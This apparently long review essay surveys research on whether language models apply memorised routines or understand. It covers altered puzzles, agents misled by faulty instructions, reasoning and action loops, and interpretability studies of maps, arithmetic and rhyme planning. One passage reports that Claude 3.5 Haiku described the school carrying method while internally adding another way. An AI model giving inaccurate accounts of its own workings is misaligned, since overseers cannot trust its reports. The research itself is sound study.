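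The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% of these questions right, while five doctors averaged 66%. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, and the other models dated from 2024 or earlier. The test has no unaltered versions of the questions, so the scores can't be used to separate errors caused by habit from errors caused by difficulty. Most of the doctors disagreed with the answer key on 20 of the 100 questions, which raises some doubt about the key. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, almost the same as its overall score, so they were no harder than usual for the model.

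### The Tower of Hanoi with a new rule

Much newer models have done better on an altered version of a classic puzzle. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, in a simulated world of building tasks and mechanical puzzles, where a model acts and sees the result. As a side check, it also tested them on a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, both in its standard form and with an added rule that the smallest disk may not move directly between pegs A and C. All ten models solved both versions.

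The standard solution, which takes 15 moves to bring the stack from A to C, breaks the added rule. The smallest disk makes every other move, always going from A to B to C and back to A, so it moves directly from C to A on the fifth and eleventh moves. A model that recited this solution would break the rule on its fifth move. Under the added rule, the disk has to stop at B on the way from C to A each time, which brings the total to 17 moves.

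This is good evidence that the familiar solution didn't mislead these models, but the test was easy. Even the two weakest models, MiMo V2.6 Pro and Step 5 Preview, solved both versions of the Tower of Hanoi, though they solved only 7% of SpaceAct's main tasks, no more than a program that chose valid actions at random. Ten successes out of ten also don't rule out occasional failures. If models failed a quarter of the time, all ten would still succeed in about one such test in 18.

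SpaceAct also normally reports the result of every action. If the Tower of Hanoi check worked the same way, a model could have started on the standard solution, learned that its fifth move was not allowed, and switched to a route through peg B. The model that solved the rabbit puzzle in the usual way received no such feedback.

The main tasks include another pair of puzzles that differ by one rule. In the first, the model slides vehicles around a crowded board to let one of them out. In the second, one vehicle can move in only one direction, which rules out a useful backward move and lengthens the shortest solution from 10 moves to 12. Seven of the ten models solved the first and six solved the second, but each had only one try, so a difference of one model means little. This pair is also a weaker test of habit, because the solution to a particular arrangement of vehicles is unlikely to be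 as well known as the Tower of Hanoi's.

Two other kinds of task included hidden changes to the physics, such as a slight tilt in a sheet of ice. The average score was 46.5 without the changes and 46.6 with them. Here too, the models could find out what had changed by acting and watching what happened.

Shi and colleagues say the results on the two pairs of puzzles are consistent with planning but can't rule out memorisation, since a restricted Tower of Hanoi may have appeared in a model's training data. A stricter test would use a newly invented restriction and require the model to write out every move before receiving the result of any of them.

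## What do AI agents do when something changes in the middle of a task?

An agent works one action at a time, so an experimenter can change something between actions, as Fabre did. When researchers gave agents faulty information in 2026, the agents often carried on and got the task wrong. Agents also get stuck repeating the same actions, sometimes without any interference.

### Faults in the instructions

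In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models on 25 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, and on 25 that involve several software applications. Before each run, they altered one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedure, notes from an earlier conversation, or the description of its tools. They removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or introduced an error, for a total of twelve kinds of change. The right answer stayed the same, and an agent that lacked a fact could ask a simulated user for it.

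The table gives the scores of six of the models, out of 100.

| Model | Professional tasks, unaltered | Professional tasks, altered | Software tasks, unaltered | Software tasks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
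| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

All ten models did worse on the altered tasks. Each unaltered score comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so a drop of a few points may be chance, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point drop is too large to explain that way. More capable models tended to lose less. On average, the three ranked highest on a general index of ability lost less than half as large a share of their scores as the other seven. With only ten models, this could be a coincidence, and there are clear exceptions. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, but one lost 4% of its score on the professional tasks and the other lost 47%.

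In one banking task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would create. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and the buyer was paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earned $466 million. If the market also values the acquired earnings at 17.1 times, the gain is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could read. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied them by 4.5, and gave the purchase price, $2,097 million, as the gain.

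The researchers then read the records of all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the unaltered task but failed an altered version. In 27 of them, the agent never noted a possible problem. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem and gave up. It never identified its instructions, notes or tools as a possible cause. In 13 cases it accepted a wrong value and used it to the end. The sample includes only failures by the model whose performance fell most on the professional tasks, so it can't show how often agents detect and correct faults. Some of the failures may also be due to chance variation between runs.

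A fault's visibility seems to matter more than its size. The success rate of Tencent's model Hunyuan-3-High fell by about five percentage points when a tool was removed or a non-existent one was added, and by 21 when a real tool was given a false description, though each figure rests on only about 20 cases. An agent that calls a non-existent tool gets an error message, but a misdescribed tool still works, so the agent has nothing to react to. MYCIN had the same weakness. It stopped when given a bacterium it had no record of, but carried on when given cholera.

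On altered tasks, Hunyuan's successful runs also used 73% more tokens on average, although the median successful run used about as many as before. A few extremely long runs account for the higher average, and some of those looked like loops.

### Carrying on regardless

In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced faults partway through tasks. They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Eight models did each task with and without a fault at one of the steps. The researchers checked the final answer and judged whether each step advanced the task, meaning that the agent finished the step and produced what the next one needed.

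| Where the fault was | Fall in correct final answers (points) | Fall in steps that advanced the task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, units or conditions of the problem | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Evidence | 21.7 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Pressure towards a conclusion | 31.5 | 17.5 |

Faulty evidence lowered the agents' accuracy by 22 points but hardly slowed them down. Anyone checking only the agents' progress would have seen almost nothing wrong. Fabre's white-edged Sphex similarly sealed her burrow after he had taken her locust away.

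Some of these failures may be unavoidable. Lyu and colleagues altered the data in a problem but still counted only the original answer as right. An agent can reach that answer only if something else in the task reveals the alteration. If nothing does, calculating from the altered data is sensible, but the agent gets no credit for it.

When data had been altered, 58% of failures appeared at least two steps after the fault, when the agent used the numbers. Of the effects that spread beyond the step where they first appeared, 83% remained at the end of the task.

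Models that did better on the clean tasks did not always cope better with a false premise, either. GPT-5.6 fell from 96% on the clean tasks to 65% when given a false premise, while GPT-5.5 fell from 95% to 74%. Claude Opus 5 started lower than both, at 89%, and fell to 72%.

### Why repetition feeds on itself

These agents went ahead when they should have stopped to check. The wasp in the cricket test makes the opposite mistake, repeating a check it doesn't need, and language models can do that too.

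What a language model has just written affects what it is likely to write next. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model the same sentence over and over and measured how probable each word of the next copy became. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the words were more probable than before. The probabilities rose further with each copy and then levelled off. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) gives an extreme case, in which repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Speech models behave similarly. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), the more often researchers slipped the word "purple" into a conversation, the more often the models said it.

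Copying is usually a good rule, because a name that has come up once in a document will probably come up again. But people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Only about 0.02% of sentences in one large sample of Wikipedia are repeated this way, so training on such text includes very few examples of a writer breaking out of a loop.

A wasp with the same small chance of breaking out on every round will get out eventually. A system whose chance shrinks as it repeats itself may never do so. Suppose the chance is 30% on the first round and halves each time. The chance of still being in the loop is then

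0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × 0.9625 × …

which levels off at about 51%. If the chance had stayed at 30%, fewer than 3% of runs would still be looping after ten rounds. The numbers are invented, but they show how a text predictor could loop for ever even though it might escape at any step.

Developers can counter this by adding randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token.

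### Reasoning in circles

Reasoning models write a lot before they answer, which gives them more chances to get stuck in a loop. *AgentVQA* (2026) reproduces GLM-4.1V-Thinking's reasoning about a video of someone laying out shapes. In the reasoning, the person places a triangle next to the circle, then another triangle, then another, and the model makes no further progress.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on AIME problems. It counted a response as a loop if it contained the same stretch of about 30 words at least 20 times. At a temperature of zero, a small Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses, and one about twenty times larger looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of the hardest third of the problems and 13% of the easiest third. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops,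 but the small models still wrote much longer answers than the large ones.

A simple case shows why hard problems should cause loops. Suppose a model learns from worked solutions in which the writer takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the right step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five 14%. Going back to the start is easy to learn, so the model still gives it 30%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the likeliest option, so it goes back every time, even though the writer usually went forward. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on a maze-like task of this kind. At a temperature of zero, it kept moving back and forth between the start and the first junction, and it reached the goal 5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

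A model can detect that something is wrong without detecting that it is repeating itself. While working on an AIME problem about counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. It then repeated the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times. It reacted to the contradiction each time, but its earlier attempts did not change what it did next.

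*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning models "self-aware" when they are trapped in a loop. Its evidence is a simple program that reads a model's internal activity at the end of each paragraph and tells repetitive paragraphs from useful ones, usually with about 90% accuracy. But this doesn't show that the model is aware of the loop, since a separate program detected the signal while the model went on repeating itself.

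The program can also cut off the repetitive text and prompt the model to finish. This shortened one small Qwen model's answers to difficult science questions by 54%, while its accuracy fell from 45% to 42%.

Xie and colleagues say that models seldom get out of such loops unaided. Their figures support this at a temperature of zero, where 82% to 98% of what that Qwen model wrote after it got stuck was repetitive, depending on the test. At a temperature of 0.6, however, the share ranged from 14% to 77%, so the model must often have got out by itself.

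Stronger models loop much less. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) put together 700 problems likely to cause loops, including long divisions and logical paradoxes. One small DeepSeek model looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5%, and neither looped on ordinary AIME problems.

In a small DeepSeek model that Duan and colleagues examined closely, the reasoning restated the same ideas in different words before it began repeating itself word for word. They built a monitor to detect early signs of this. It caught between 64% and 76% of loops, typically about 45 sentences in advance, but it also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of the runs that didn't loop. In a model that rarely loops, most alarms would therefore be false. For example, if one run in 20 looped and the monitor caught 76% of loops but wrongly flagged 28%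 of other runs, only about one in eight of its alarms would be correct.

### Repeating an action that changes nothing

Loops of actions are closer to the wasp's, because the agent gets a result each time. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted every action that exactly repeated an earlier one and returned exactly the same result. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for a server it hadn't visited and found one at row 3, column 0. It later searched twice more without marking that server as visited, so it found the same one both times. It marked the server only afterwards. The agent had left out the one step that would have changed the result, and nobody had interfered. The wasp, by contrast, does her part and the experimenter undoes it.

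Most of the tests used CodeGym, a collection of programming problems that agents solve by calling tools. In these tests, the Qwen models had a limit of 30 rounds. Agents on long jobs often have to replace older parts of their record with a summary to save space, so the researchers tested them both with the full record and with older parts summarized. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model repeated itself at least once.

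| Model | Full record | Summarised record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 44 |

Looping was more common in long text games. Qwen3-8B looped in 55% of runs of ALFWorld, a game of household errands, and in 97% of runs of ScienceWorld, a game of school science experiments, though loops are counted differently in each game.

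In Wooldridge's account, the wasp repeats herself because nothing in her program records the last visit. Researchers can test that explanation on an agent by deleting its record of what it just did. Chen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at 300 points during its tasks, kept or deleted the record of its latest action, and had it choose its next action eight times. It repeated the latest action in 3% of choices with the record and 49% without it. So a missing record causes loops, but it can't be the only cause, because the model also looped in 29% of tasks with its full record.

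The agent also distinguished, imperfectly, between pointless and useful repeats. When it had really looped, it repeated the action in 17% of choices if it had the record. When the same action had earlier returned a different result, so that another try might reveal something new, it repeated the action in 52% of choices. Nobody has tested whether wasps make this distinction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the tasks in which it looped and 12% of the others. This doesn't prove that looping causes failure, since a hard task could cause both. Training a model not to loop is a better test. Chen and colleagues collected 8,000 moments at which Qwen3-8B had repeated itself, paired each with the action that later ended the loop, and trained the model to prefer that action. It then looped in 6% of tasks instead of 57% and took 5 steps instead of 15, but its success rate only rose from 25% to 26%. This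 model had mostly looped on tasks it would have failed anyway. Two larger Qwen models each solved about 7% more of the tasks after the same training, so looping had probably caused some of their failures.

Training reduced looping partly by making the model stop sooner. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained one declared the task finished 24% of the time, up from 4%. That resembles the five wasps that gave up in Brockmann's experiment more than the ten that dragged their prey in. Unlike the wasps that gave up, which lost their prey, the agent lost nothing by stopping early. On the tasks it now finished early, it was right as often as the untrained model had been after 13 steps.

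### Who does the noticing?

Many systems use a separate program to detect loops, whereas Hofstadter imagined a detector inside the mind. OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action has produced the same result four times in a row. Chen and colleagues tried a stricter program that blocked every repeated action and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat in 71% of tasks, compared with 70% when repeats weren't blocked.

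*PokeRL* (2026) describes agents that learn the opening of the video game Pokémon Red by trial and error. They aren't language models, but they too get stuck, so their designers took similar precautions, adding modules to deal with loops and pointless button-pressing. With these modules, the agents learned to leave the house, explore the first town and win a battle.

Some models eventually stop repeating themselves without help, but often too late. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested o1 and GPT-4o on a type of puzzle that biologists also give to animals, a board with four moving parts that block one another. The solver has 20 moves to find out which part frees which. The models often repeated a sequence of three or more moves, and they frequently ran out of moves before they stopped repeating it.

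Oddly, GPT-4o did better on a simulated version of the puzzle when some reports of what its moves had done were false. It solved the puzzle in 23% of trials with accurate reports, and in roughly 66% when Zenkri and Brock reversed the reported outcome of about 40% of its moves. Its loops also became about a quarter less common. The false reports may have broken up the pattern that the model was continuing, but the evidence is indirect, because a trial that ends quickly in success also leaves less time for a loop.

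### How do the agents compare with the wasps?

*DeLoop* counts even a single repeat as a loop, so almost every wasp in the cricket tests would count as looping. When Qwen3-8B worked from summaries, its looping runs averaged 6.5 repeats. The Peckhams' wasp broke out of the loop after a similar number, four to seven, while 12 of Brockmann's 31 wasps completed fifteen. But the counts for both the agent and the wasps depend partly on when the test ended, and the agent had only 30 rounds.

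Unlike individual wasps, all copies of Qwen3-8B are identical, so two runs differ only because of the task or the random choices made along the way. That makes agents much easier to study. Researchers returned the agent to exactly the same state eight times and watched what it did each time, which would be impossible with a wasp.

The Peckhams' wasp didn't get quicker from one day to the next. An ordinary agent doesn't get quicker between runs either, because its network stays the same and each run begins without a record of the last, unless someone saves notes for it. It learns across runs only when developers train it again. Such training can carry over to other kinds of tasks. After training only on CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 6% of web research tasks, down from 22%.

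Agents may do worse when they are misled repeatedly within a run. Accuracy fell by 45 points when Lyu and colleagues gave agents one misleading suggestion about method, and by 72 when they gave three. Several of the wasps, by contrast, changed what they did after enough repeats of the same trick.

None of these experiments reproduces Fabre's exactly. A researcher could do so by telling an agent to check a folder for errors before putting a file in it, then moving the file away during every check. The number of checks before the agent changed its approach could be compared directly with the wasps' scores. The researcher should also try a version in which the agent knows that other people are using the folder, because then it has a good reason to check again.

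## Does the inside of a language model show routines or understanding?

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, like a child who knows 12 × 12 by heart and a child who can multiply. Fabre could only infer what went on inside his wasp from her behaviour, but researchers can read a model's internal activity and change it to see what happens. They have found both collections of narrow rules and well-organised methods, sometimes in the same model.

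### A street map implied by taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks never saw a map. They learned to predict the next direction, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes altered to imitate traffic, and one from routes that wandered at random.

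All three networks appeared expert. Their top-ranked next turn was almost always legal, meaning that a real street ran in that direction, and 97% of the shortest-route network's journeys were the shortest possible.

However, a high share of legal moves can be misleading. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. Columns rarely fill up, so someone who picks them at random will nearly always make a legal move without keeping track of the board.

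Vafa and colleagues therefore reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, using real streets wherever possible. The random-route network's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The researchers also built a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone could not explain the network's false streets.

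They also forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Network learned from | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
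| Random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes used in training averaged about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step would interrupt roughly a third of journeys. The shortest-route network's score fell by 30 points, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a journey fail. Its training contained no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn, because a shortest route never includes one. The random-route network was trained on about 30 times as many routes, with plenty of wandering in them. Even so, its score fell to 51% when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

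### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the random-route network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal activity whenever the taxi was there, then subtracted its overall average to get a pattern characteristic of that intersection. On new routes, they could use these patterns to locate the taxi with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

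A pattern that researchers can read may not affect what the network does. To check, they removed the pattern for the taxi's real position and inserted the pattern for another intersection. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. Inserting the pattern for a random intersection produced that turn in only 8% of trials. They also found an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

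So this network did have a good map, but it sometimes lost track of the taxi's location. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, and if the signal for the right one weakens, a wrong one can take over. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination. That situation made up 0.1% of the network's usual journeys but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange map.

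When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of test journeys with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success in the hardest detour test rose only from 63% to 72%, so either the correction was incomplete or something else was also causing failures.

Beckmann and colleagues' work also casts doubt on one of the 2024 tests. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same onward journeys after both. The random-route network passed this test only half the time. They examined 146 such pairs, including 94 that failed, and found that the network had located the taxi correctly in every one. It failed because the onward journeys were hard and it later lost track of the taxi.

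The two networks trained on shortest routes really did lack a complete map. The same method could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. A much smaller network trained on random routes had a good map, so size doesn't explain the difference. One network had a faithful map and two had only fragments, but their almost perfect turns had hidden this difference.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

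Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too, from their geometry. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

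To find out whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. One contained a single mass and no distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

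The network therefore had no single rule for force that it applied everywhere. It didn't need one, because the simulated planets didn't pull on one another and Kepler's laws were enough to describe every orbit. Kepler would also have failed this test, since he didn't know Newton's law. The study shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the deeper law, but the network may still have learned something general about orbits.

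In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three general models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most results were poor. The researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law but failed to recognise it in a list of numbers.

### How language models add

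In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four open language models answered problems such as 226 − 68. They found that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range a little more likely. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Many of these small effects add up to make the right answer, 158, the most likely. The researchers found neither the column method that children learn nor a stored table of answers. They call what they found a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

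They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and less on other problems. With no neurons switched off, the problems that one model got wrong had more relevant rules than those it got right, but together the rules supported the correct answer slightly less.

A bag of rules can give an exact answer even if each rule does only part of the calculation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum and another works out its last digit, so neither can add on its own. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the estimate as about 92. If the estimate is off by no more than four, the sum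 lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned from people's explanations how to explain sums, but had to learn to do them another way. A model's account of how it works is therefore poor evidence, whether it sounds intelligent or mechanical.

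Beckmann and Queloz also describe a small network that did find one compact method. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on sums that wrap round at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12. At first it memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through them, it was getting nearly all the new ones right. It had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. A rotation wraps round by itself, so one operation works for every pair of numbers. The network switched from memorising to this method only when the training also penalised large internal weights, which favours simpler solutions.

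### Planning a rhyme

In the routine that Wooldridge described, finishing one step triggers the next. But a poet who wants a rhyme has to choose the ending first and then write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model added a line that ended with "a starving rabbit".

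The researchers found internal patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Of the points in the poem they tested, the insertion worked only at the line break. The words in the line therefore depended partly on something the model had computed before starting it.

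It is unclear how often the model plans words in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some plans. They also say that the method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish.

The researchers used the same method to study how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model internally went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that, alongside these two steps, the model used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

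### One mechanism or many?

On one view, understanding a subject means having a single principle that covers all of it, as Newton's law of gravitation covers both falling apples and orbiting planets. By the similar standard used in the 2024 taxi study, a network has recovered the map only if it allows every legal route and no illegal ones. None of the networks met that standard, and few taxi drivers would meet it either.

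On another view, understanding is a matter of connections, and a system can have more or fewer of them. Beckmann and Queloz begin from Ludwig Wittgenstein's description of understanding as "seeing connections" and distinguish three levels:

- **Concepts.** The model connects different appearances of one thing. A pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures.
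- **Facts about the world.** The model connects things with one another and may keep track as they change. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept an internal record of the board. When researchers flipped a disc in that record, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
- **Principles.** The model connects many facts through one rule, as the network that added angles did.

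In a large model, they argue, mechanisms at all these levels run in parallel with memorised text and the kind of shortcut that leads a model to mistake a hillside for sheep, a combination they call a "motley mix". It resembles Dennett's picture of comprehension built up from lesser competences, except that the simpler mechanisms stay active and can outweigh the better ones. For example, some models contain a mechanism that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises are absurd, so its behaviour is excessively sensitive to content even though it contains the right mechanism.

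Beckmann and Queloz don't think a mixture of mechanisms is as good as a principle. People can override their rules of thumb and look for a few principles that explain a great deal, which is why we trust someone who understands a subject to handle a new case. If a model relies on a mixture, its successes don't show which mechanism produced them, so they give us less reason to trust it with the next case.

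The line between one mechanism and many is not always sharp. The angle-adding network runs its rotation at five different speeds and combines the results, because one speed would not separate neighbouring answers clearly enough. Degrees of understanding also describe the random-route taxi network better than a yes-or-no answer, since "it has a map" and "it has no map" both leave out its tendency to lose its place. But counting any connection as partial understanding would be too loose a standard, since even MYCIN connected bacteria with drugs. Saying that a model partly understands something is informative only if researchers can name the connection and show, by changing it, that the model uses it.

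### "Just" predicting the next word

*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) argues that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. Some critics think that what happens inside a language model doesn't matter, because the model is just a next-word predictor and so cannot think or understand. The paper parodies this reasoning by calling people "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing. It adds that developers now usually train language models further, using people's ratings and automatic checks of the answers.

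This refutes a bad argument, but it doesn't show that language models understand, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that it does. For example, all three taxi networks learned by predicting the next direction, but only one acquired a good map.

### What applies to current models

The taxi and orbit networks were small and learned from one kind of data. A current language model is trained on many kinds of text about streets and gravity, so the failure rates of these networks are weak evidence of how it would perform. The arithmetic studies used models from 2024 and earlier, which had to answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out the column method or run a program, so how it would do a sum without writing out steps may not affect whether it gets the sum right.

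The 2024 taxi study also tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues for each, and scored only 21% for consistency. The other models scored between 8% and 53%. These models are old. Beckmann and colleagues have also shown that a network can fail the taxi version of this test even when it encodes the taxi's exact location.

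The finding most likely to apply to current models is that good and poor mechanisms can work side by side, because Lindsey and colleagues found this in a commercial language model. The range of the training data should also still affect what a network learns, and a high score should still be able to hide differences in what it learned. Checking this in a current reasoning model would take a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to interpret its method's results for a prompt of only tens of words, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

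## Do these failures show a missing ability or a flaw in the test?

A wrong answer can come from a missing ability, from something that interferes with an ability the system has, or from a faulty question. The taxi network trained on random routes had a good map of Manhattan, but it made illegal turns because it sometimes lost track of its position. Someone who looked only at its turns would have concluded that it had no map.

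### When is an excuse a good one?

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks how we can tell whether a machine's strange errors reflect a deep or a superficial difference from people. Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failed test always means a missing ability. An auxiliary factor, such as a student's nerves, affects the score but isn't part of the ability being tested. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, a model with no training in answering questions fails a test about a story character's false belief because it can't reply in the required format. The probabilities it gives to different endings of the story may still show that it can identify the right one.

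Researchers often apply the distinction between competence and performance to people but not to models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that they tend to dismiss people's grammatical slips as performance errors but expect near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Researchers can correct for it by giving people the same test.

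People can also use the distinction to excuse any failure, by saying that the ability is there but hidden. A good excuse names what caused the failure and predicts that performance will recover when a tester removes that cause without supplying the missing ability. One excuse for the wasp's repeated visits is that it goes underground to turn round. This fails for Teschner's *Ammophila sabulosa*, which repeated the visit just as often when they turned above ground. Brockmann's persistent wasps could pull the prey in from its original place, but this doesn't show that they could have done so from anywhere else.

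### People who keep to a learned formula

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that habit can strongly affect people even when they have the ability to solve a problem. He asked people to measure out water using three jars, A, B and C. In one practice problem, described in Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

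After several problems of this kind, participants got one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The long formula still works, but so does 23 − 3. A later problem could be solved only by the short method. Of the people who had practised the long formula, 64% failed this later problem, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 American students to different amounts of practice. The table shows the percentage of each group that used the short method on both early problems, solved the problem that had only a short solution, and used the short method on both later problems.

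| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method, early | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the short-only problem | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Short method, later | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

The practised groups averaged only about a dozen people each, so small differences between groups mean little. But the overall effect is large, and random assignment rules out the explanation that the people who practised most were worse at arithmetic. After 40 practice problems, more than half of the university students failed a problem that only required subtracting 3 from another number. University students can do that, so the failure was one of performance rather than ability.

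Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of Luchins's subjects found a short solution after he told them "Don't be blind". A model that gives the familiar answer to an altered puzzle may likewise be able to solve it, but the comparison is limited because the subjects picked up their habit in one session, while a model's habits come from its whole training. A description of the experiment reproduced by Psychology Software Tools also says that most attempts to prevent or weaken the Einstellung effect were ineffective.

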